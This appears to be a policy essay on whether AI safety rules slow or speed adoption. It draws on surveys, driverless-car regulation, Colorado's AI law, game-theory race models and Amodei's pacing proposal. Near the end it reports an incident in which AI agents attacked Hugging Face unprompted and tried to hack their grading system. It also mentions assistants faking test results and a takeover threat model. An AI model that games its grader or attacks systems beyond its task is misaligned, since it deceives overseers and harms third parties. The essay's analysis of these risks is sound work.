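A hospital that wants to buy AI software can't easily tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, because every seller says its product works. Cautious hospitals therefore wait, and even the makers of good systems lose sales. An outside test could solve this problem if buyers trust the tester and the test covers their concerns. Defenders of regulation hope that safety rules will speed up adoption in this way.

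Surveys suggest that people want such checks. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66 per cent used AI regularly, so at least a fifth of the sample regularly used AI despite being unwilling to trust it.

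Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. The public relations firm Edelman found in 2025 that 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. The surveys of use don't show China far ahead, as they should if trust determined use.

China's AI rules can't be credited with its people's trust in AI. Edelman's Chinese respondents also report unusually high trust in government, business and the media, and for decades they have seen new technology arrive alongside rising incomes. Some may also be guarded with pollsters. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did when the survey concealed individual answers. AI is a less dangerous subject than the Party, but the government promotes it heavily, so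 some respondents may still hesitate to criticise it.

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from other differences between countries. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people how they would feel about AI systems with a certification label. The label increased their trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high.

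Managers reacted differently in a larger experiment by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Benjamin Larsen, Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb (2022). The researchers recruited more than a thousand American managers and gave randomly chosen groups of them information about possible AI regulations. Reading it made managers take safety, privacy and bias more seriously, but also plan to adopt less AI. They intended to spend more on strategy and less on training staff and buying software.

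Both experiments measured intentions, which people often don't act on. Their results are compatible, because the people who saw a label were reassured without having to do anything, while the managers were reading about duties that could fall on their own firms. A rule is therefore more likely to encourage adoption if the seller has to do the work of complying.

Most firms that do not use AI may be holding back for reasons other than fear that it is unreliable. In US Census Bureau surveys in late 2023 and early 2024, firms that did not use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business, which a safety certificate would not change. European firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often told Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, that they lacked the expertise, though many also mentioned unclear legal consequences.

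Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard insurance wording, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business that can't insure a system has a good reason not to install it. But insurers can also arrange their own checks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, tests AI agents against its own standard and insures those that pass, without any law requiring it.

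Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 are unlikely to reassure many buyers, because they address dangers other than the ones that worry most buyers. A hospital that fears an AI system will misread a scan learns little from a report on whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few customers are waiting for these laws before they buy, though the laws might still increase adoption by preventing a disaster.

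Strict laws don't seem to put many people off using AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 33 per cent of working-age Americans used it by Microsoft's measure, ranking the United States 21st in the world. Ireland and France, both subject to European privacy law and the AI Act, were close to 50 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's report. These figures don't prove that regulation helped, because many other things affect them and Europe has postponed its main duties on high-risk uses.

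### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best test so far of how safety, regulation and adoption affect one another, because American companies have run them for years under very different rules. California requires companies to get permission from its Department of Motor Vehicles to put the cars on the road, and from a second regulator to charge passengers, whereas no frontier model needs a licence like this.

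On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, an accusation Cruise denied. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the whole video to officials over a poor internet connection but had not told them about the dragging.

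Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money it would still need, so the accident was probably one of several causes. Cruise's handling of the accident did separate, lasting damage, because the regulator whose permission it needed no longer trusted it.

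Cruise's competition was mostly Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold across the period of Cruise's collapse, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Baidu, its main Chinese rival, reported reaching 250,000 a week about six months later. Fortune put Waymo's weekly rides at more than half a million in November 2026, well short of the company's target. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo had said it was on course for a million a week by the end of 2026.

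Waymo's safety record is the obvious argument for its cars. Waymo calculates that in 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, they were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. The calculation is the company's own, but an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re found a reduction too, with 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

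Despite this record, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction closure on Route 101 and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) explains that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, and that the new one will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The order covers only California, contrary to that headline, but Waymo itself extended the pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

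The ban is compatible with Waymo's safety record. The 82 per cent reduction comes from comparing its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets, so it is little evidence of how the cars behave among road workers on a freeway. The DMV also restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and rides on city streets continued.

Opponents of regulation can point to how long licensing took. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, under Arizona's light rules, but could not charge for fully driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Waymo spent some of those three years learning to drive in a harder city. California's caution probably caused part of the remaining delay, and its residents went without a service that appears to prevent injuries.

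Public opinion mattered less than either side might expect, and less than the regulator's trust. The motoring association AAA found that 68 per cent of American drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66 per cent in early 2024, a few months after the Cruise accident. The accident had no visible effect on this already widespread fear, which did not stop Waymo from growing. A company operating in a few cities needs only a minority of people to be willing to ride, and its rides may win over others.

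### The backlash argument

Like Frazier and Rozenshtein, Alexander thinks modest rules now could prevent much harsher ones after an accident. He imagines that even a small catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that made a handful of people ill, could make governments overreact and restrict AI as severely as they restricted aviation after the attacks of September 2001. He considers rules that add 1 per cent to training costs "probably worth it" if they halve the chance of such a catastrophe.

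His example can be converted into days. By the earlier calculation, a rule that raises training costs by 1 per cent sets developers back about three days. Suppose the rule also halves a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident in the next few years. It then prevents a backlash one time in 20, so on average it saves developers time if the backlash would have delayed them by more than 60 days.

Backlashes can last much longer. American regulators had left much of the safety checking of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing itself. After two crashes killed 346 people, they grounded the plane for 20 months from March 2019, and Boeing lost ground to its European rival, Airbus. China was the first country to ground the plane and among the last to let it fly again, so weak oversight at home cost an American company sales abroad.

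The weak point in Alexander's argument is the assumption that a rule would halve the risk, since nobody knows how much a duty to publish a safety framework reduces the chance of a disaster. It is also unclear how widely a backlash would spread. California punished Cruise and let Waymo keep growing, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight nuclear reactors that had nothing wrong with them and later closed the rest. Testing and incident reports may be most useful for showing regulators which companies are careful, because regulators who know this have less reason to stop everyone.

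China could face a backlash too. Singer suggests in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that AI could spread so quickly there that it causes unrest, especially if graduates can't find work. Chinese technology companies have already had to switch off some AI features for four days to prevent cheating in the national university entrance exam.

### Colorado and the application layer

Laws that regulate the users of AI are the most serious threat to adoption. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated systems). It would have required employers, schools and hospitals that used AI in important decisions to assess their systems every year, tell people they were using AI and let them appeal.

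A duty on users falls on everyone who wants the technology, whereas only a handful of very rich companies bear a duty on developers. If each of Colorado's assessments had cost $6,800, like California's privacy assessments, 10,000 users would have paid $68 million a year, almost three times Alexander's estimate for a frontier developer's safety testing.

He expects the larger loss to come from caution. Some organisations would never try AI, some start-ups would fail, and customers afraid of lawsuits would all buy from whichever supplier had the best lawyers. A lead in computing power would not necessarily make up for these losses. He adds that campaigners worried about catastrophic AI have no reason to want any of this, since a school does not need a yearly check on whether it has created a hostile superintelligence. He would ask for precautions only from AI developers and places such as nuclear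 missile silos and high-security biology laboratories.

Alexander somewhat overstates the burden on small organisations. The act excused many employers with fewer than 50 staff from the yearly assessments if they did not train the system on their own data. It also never took effect. Governor Jared Polis complained about its complexity when he signed it, and businesses lobbied hard against it. xAI then sued, and the state agreed not to enforce the act while the court considered the case. The legislature replaced the act in May 2026, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

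The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and is much narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out the changes:

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that AI is involved | Yes | Yes |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

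Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new AI law, and until 2030 most offenders will have 60 days to fix a problem before facing enforcement. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Small users still have some reason to worry. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, while California's similar rules exempt many smaller businesses. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least a year to prepare after the final rules appear. It also complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that Colorado has published no estimate of the cost. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, want stronger rules.

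A law that gives job applicants the right to an explanation could make AI hiring software fairer without making employers more likely to buy it, since employers would have to write the explanations. The law would increase adoption only among employers who had held back because they feared that applicants would object.

Krishnan doubts that legislators will keep duties on developers separate from duties on users, and he cites Colorado's law as proof that they have already mixed the two. He is right about that law, since both versions regulate developers as well as users, and the new one requires developers to supply documents on a system's training data, limits and proper use. He also lists state laws on deepfakes, training data and chatbots that identify themselves, each with different requirements. A company that sells one product nationwide has to deal with all of these laws, whether they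 regulate developers or users.

But Colorado's law is a law on the use of AI that also covers developers, so it isn't an example of a frontier safety law spreading to users. SB 53 places no duty on a school or hospital that uses a chatbot. Developers can still pass some of the burden on to customers by blocking requests or keeping their data for longer, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable. Those effects matter, but they are much smaller than a legal duty on every user.

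No one has yet measured how much a law like Colorado's deters people from using AI. From January, researchers could compare AI use by Colorado's employers with use in neighbouring states before and after the law takes effect.

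## When does it pay one country to take more care than its rival?

A country that accepts the burden of a safety rule hopes to get safer technology. If a careless rival builds the decisive system first, the country may bear that burden and gain nothing. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when extra care is worthwhile. Their models are much too simple to predict what the United States and China will do, but they show which facts matter most.

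### The basic model

Most later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

*score* = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

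A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much each side dislikes the other's victory. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower must set its own more than Δ lower to overtake. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 if enmity is 1, but 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, because a less hostile follower is more willing to let a careful leader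 win.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

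Teams that know they are almost level have the most to gain from cutting corners. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

### A rule that binds only the leader

To see what a unilateral rule does in this model, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, while the rival has a capability of 0.5 and takes no care.

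| Case | Leader's score | Rival's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses a safety of 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Leader | 75% |
| A rule makes the leader choose 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Rival | 100% |
| Same rule, but the leader's capability is 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Leader | 50% |
| Same rule, original capabilities, both sides bound | 0.3 | 0 | Leader | 50% |

In this model, a rule that demands less than 0.3 shrinks the leader's margin but doesn't change who wins. A stricter rule makes the careless side win and disaster more likely than it was without the rule. The same rule is safe if the lead is 0.6, or if the rival has to follow it too.

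The rival in this example is irrationally reckless, because winning guarantees its own ruin. With an enmity of 0.8, a rival that wanted to avoid disaster would still overtake a leader bound to a safety level of 0.5, but it would cut its own safety only to just under 0.2, making the chance of disaster about 80 per cent. Without the rule, the leader would have chosen 0.375 and the chance would have been 62.5 per cent, so the strict rule also raises the chance of disaster against a rational rival.

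This is a problem for supporters of modest rules. If a leader already takes as much care as it can without being overtaken, a rule that demands less changes nothing. But companies train frontier models, and they race against domestic competitors as well as foreign ones. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, the best Chinese company has 0.5, and enmity between all of them is 1. The top company is only 0.05 ahead of its nearest competitor, so it can choose a safety of only 0.05 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 95 per cent. A law that makes both American companies choose at least 0.25 lowers the chance to 75 per cent or less, and the Chinese company still loses. American companies probably mind each other's success less than China's, which would make the improvement smaller. Even so, this is the best case for a unilateral rule under the model,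 because the law stops domestic competitors from cutting safety to beat each other when their lead over foreign rivals leaves room for more care.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied a similar contest among companies. Each company gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and each races harder when there are more competitors. If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, competition for commercial leadership accounts for about 65 per cent of the danger beyond what would exist under a common rule. If the chance is 25 per cent, it accounts for 44 per cent. Gan also found that safety audits don't slow the race unless they come with a limit on speed, because each company still gains as much by going faster. By that reasoning, a disclosure law like California's SB 53 might make individual models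 safer without reducing the pressure to hurry.

The lead in these examples is a score, which is not straightforward to convert into months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, how long the leader could stop completely before the follower caught up. If the follower moves at half the leader's speed, a six-month lag gives the leader 12 months of catch-up time. The catch-up time limits how strict a unilateral rule can be.

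A country may also be able to bind a rival without waiting for it to pass the same law. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The pact is self-enforcing if both sides do better by keeping it, which depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Luck, hostility and the price of safety

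In the basic model the higher score always wins, so a tiny shortfall loses everything. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore made victory a matter of probability:

*leader's chance of winning* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *gap*))

The gap is the leader's score minus the rival's, exp is the exponential function, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is high, even a small gap almost guarantees that the leader wins.

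Whether the strict rule raises or lowers the chance of disaster can depend on how much luck affects who wins. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and a careless rival, suppose the rule raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. If *m* is 10, so that luck matters little, the chance of disaster rises from 84 to 94 per cent. If *m* is 2, so that luck matters more, it falls from 87 to 80 per cent, because the more careful leader still has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Nobody knows which value is more realistic for AI. A strict unilateral rule is most likely to backfire if small differences in capability reliably decide the outcome.

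Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualified the earlier finding about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. This is mildly encouraging for disclosure laws, which reveal some of what each developer can do.

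*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A follower waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. A very hostile follower that is closer to the leader takes the risk, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. The danger can then fall if the follower catches up and no longer needs to take that risk. If a safety rule shrinks the leader's lead, it can therefore increase the danger well before the lead disappears, because a rival that had given up may decide that it has a chance.

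Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, questioned the assumption that every unit of safety costs one unit of capability. In their model, developers divide their compute between safety and performance, and

*safety* = *A* × (*compute spent on safety*)^α / *performance*^θ

*A* and α describe how well spending on safety works. The alignment tax, θ, describes how much harder systems are to make safe as they become more capable. If it is zero or negative, more capable systems are no harder to make safe. This might be true of driverless cars, since few people would buy dangerous ones.

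They then gave one developer cheaper compute than its competitor. A large enough advantage brought the chance of disaster close to zero, because the favoured developer could win easily and use the rest of its compute for safety. A small advantage could increase the danger, since performance might grow faster than safety. Favouring the more cautious developer helped if that developer was much more cautious than its competitor, but often did harm if it was only somewhat more cautious.

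This result supports combining safety rules with export controls. America's advantage in compute might be large enough for it to apply, but the model gives no threshold to check against real chips. The result also assumes that winning is worth the same however capable the winning system is. If developers want more capable systems for their own sake, a leader with spare compute may use it to build them instead of taking more care. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general.

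### Holding back while the rival races

Some recent models imply that a country never gains by holding back if its rival is certain to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military tasks) gets *A*, and the second gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

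If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, mutual restraint can last as long as each trusts the other. With *A* at 10, *B* at 4 and *x* at 0.3, the threshold for *c* is 1.2. Whether *c* is above or below that threshold, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too.

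The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect that threshold, because neither side loses if both stop. But again, a country doesn't benefit from stopping alone.

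This result follows in both models from the assumption that one country's restraint does not reduce the danger from the other. A rival that accelerates creates the full risk on its own, so a country that holds back gives up its chance of winning and is no safer. In the basic model, by contrast, a careful leader that still wins makes everyone safer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when a leader should choose full safety even if its rival races. A safe victory is worth 1, complete defeat 0 and disaster −*C*. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster, an estimate they draw from surveys of experts. In one of their main cases, where defeat is total and small differences in capability matter a lot, the leader should hold back if

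*C* ≥ 19.7 × *L* − 1

where *L* is the chance that the leader would lose if both sides raced.

| Leader's chance of losing if both race | How bad disaster must be for holding back to pay, as a multiple of the value of a safe win |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 |
| 25% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0 (it pays even if disaster is no worse than defeat) |

A big lead therefore makes unilateral care much easier to justify. But the paper's "moratorium" can't mean a complete stop, because a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning if both countries raced still has a 67 per cent chance after "pausing". The result applies better to a demanding safety rule than to a ban. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

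*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models a race in which the two sides can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and there is danger only while the most capable system is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both sides race. If it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last. If it is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down alone for a while, even against a rival that always races, because the period of safety is worth more than the lost ground.

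In Fudenberg and Koh's example of an intermediate case, a leader that slows down alone gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing straight away. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for longer before release, because a developer that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. Rules that make companies disclose what their internal models can do would help. Fudenberg and Koh designed their model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

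The thresholds in all these models depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. In the simplest version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual care becomes stable when recklessness carries a 51.5 per cent chance of disaster. Playing safe against an opponent who never does is the better choice only when that chance exceeds 92.1 per cent. A government can't derive the right policy from any of these numbers, but it can ask whether it has a large lead and whether its own care would make the result safer.

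### Costless care and shared accidents

Some precautions, such as training a programming assistant not to fake its test results, do not slow development at all, so a country could require them without losing ground to its rival, however small its lead. The basic model fits a cap on training compute much better than it fits these precautions.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is false for many nearer dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, though it might be true of a single superintelligence. Suppose developers in each of two countries have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. If one country halves its own risk, the total chance falls from 19 to 14.5 per cent, whoever is ahead. Unilateral care always does some good in this case, but each country has a reason to do too little, because the other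 gets part of the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, for this reason, a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows.

### What it would mean to win

In all the models with a first and second place, there is something to win. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, that AI competition has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but countries will keep developing AI. New methods also spread quickly, so racing ahead can speed up a rival. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

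They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. This exception matters because America's advantage in compute depends on lithography machines. Their argument is therefore stronger for models than for the chips that run them.

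In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that deregulating to protect national security undermines it. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". It rests on the assumptions that a lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that faster innovation makes the country safer.

Abiri rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that deregulates would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He also expects deregulation to weaken security, first by making cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, then by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging countries to deploy systems they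 can't control. Each country's deregulation gives the other a reason to follow, which leaves both more exposed.

The second part of his case is the weakest, since neither Europe's privacy law nor pollution rules generally brought companies a net gain. The short life of AI leads also helps his opponents in one way, since a small delay matters more when the gap is narrow. His security argument is better, because a country that drops testing and security requirements may speed up capabilities that its enemies then copy or steal. But he is mainly arguing against removing safeguards wholesale, which someone who opposes one expensive rule doesn't have to defend.

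One serious objection is that a rival's victory would be irreversible. If the first superintelligence could disable any later one, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes, whoever built it would win the race permanently, even if others could copy the technology a few months later. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who now wants slower development, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

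Arbel and Tokson doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce a permanent lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to give the trailing country time to start the same process. They add that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently crippling it, which they consider monstrous. But their opponents fear that China would do this to the United States, and American moral objections would not prevent that. A temporary lead could also be enough if the leading country used it quickly.

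*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the case for racing in a formula:

*security* = *own capability* − ψ × *rival's capability*

where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Any country that slows down alone becomes less secure, because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI is a future one. The conclusion follows from the formula, but only because the formula has no term for disaster. It describes a government that cares about relative power and nothing else.

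*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prospect of a decisive victory is a reason not to race. A technology powerful enough to give one country permanent military dominance would also be powerful enough to destroy its maker if it escaped control, and a rival that saw such a victory coming might attack first. The high stakes therefore make the race more dangerous as well as making victory more attractive, and the paper concludes that both countries would do better to cooperate if each could trust the other. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it is less useful to a government whose rival has refused one.

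In the basic model, a leader that believes a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) still does best by taking as much care as its lead allows. The belief rules out only measures stricter than that. Most disclosure and testing duties cause delays of days, while the lead is months, so people who disagree completely about what winning would mean can still accept them. But their disagreement matters far more for a limit on development.

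A country could also try to make coming second less disastrous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build defences against AI-enabled attacks and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt, rather than stake everything on winning the race or try to slow it. If that worked, the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese lead and could adopt stricter safety rules at home with less risk.

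## Could one country slow AI development alone?

A limit on development directly reduces a country's lead. If American developers take three months longer to reach a given level of capability and Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks by three months. The claim that unilateral rules help foreign rivals is strongest for this kind of limit. The question became urgent in September 2026, when the head of a leading American developer asked for a slower pace.

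### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation of AI. Unchecked, this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being told to, and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

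Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
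3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei accepts much of his opponents' case. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, quote his warning that how far the United States can slow down will depend on the size of its lead over authoritarian governments, above all China's. To protect that lead, he asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

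He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the American lead over China is only six to nine months. If American developers alone took an extra year and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would reach that level three to six months earlier. The United States can't gain that much time unless its lead grows or China slows down too.

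In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. It would also set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

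Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of that waiting period for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. If only American companies had to wait, the delay in automating AI research would use up between a fifth and a third of their lead, and the delay in automating white-collar work between two fifths and five sixths. The waiting period would reduce that lead far more than any disclosure law would, but it might still leave the United States ahead.

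Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead would allow, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs. The less time it needs, the more one country can achieve alone.

### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic has already started to slow itself down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Separately, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) emphasized the release pause, while *Anthropic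 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) emphasized the training delay.

Anthropic therefore plans to start training, not release, its next generation of models in January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay, and the company would use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. More than 100 staff, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security.

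He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, Lifland's model implies that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Lifland expects this promise to matter more, delaying the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The announced length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to how much of the lead it uses up.

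Delaying a release loses a company money as well as time. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that companies recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. A company that waits alone loses part of that period. If every company slowed down, each model would stay near the frontier for longer, so the loss would be smaller. Investors did not seem worried about Anthropic, whose shares rose on the news, although many things can move a share price in a single day.

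### Support and refusal

Staff at the leading companies had raised the problem of acting alone before Amodei did. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Their reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI added that a slowdown would work only if countries did it together.

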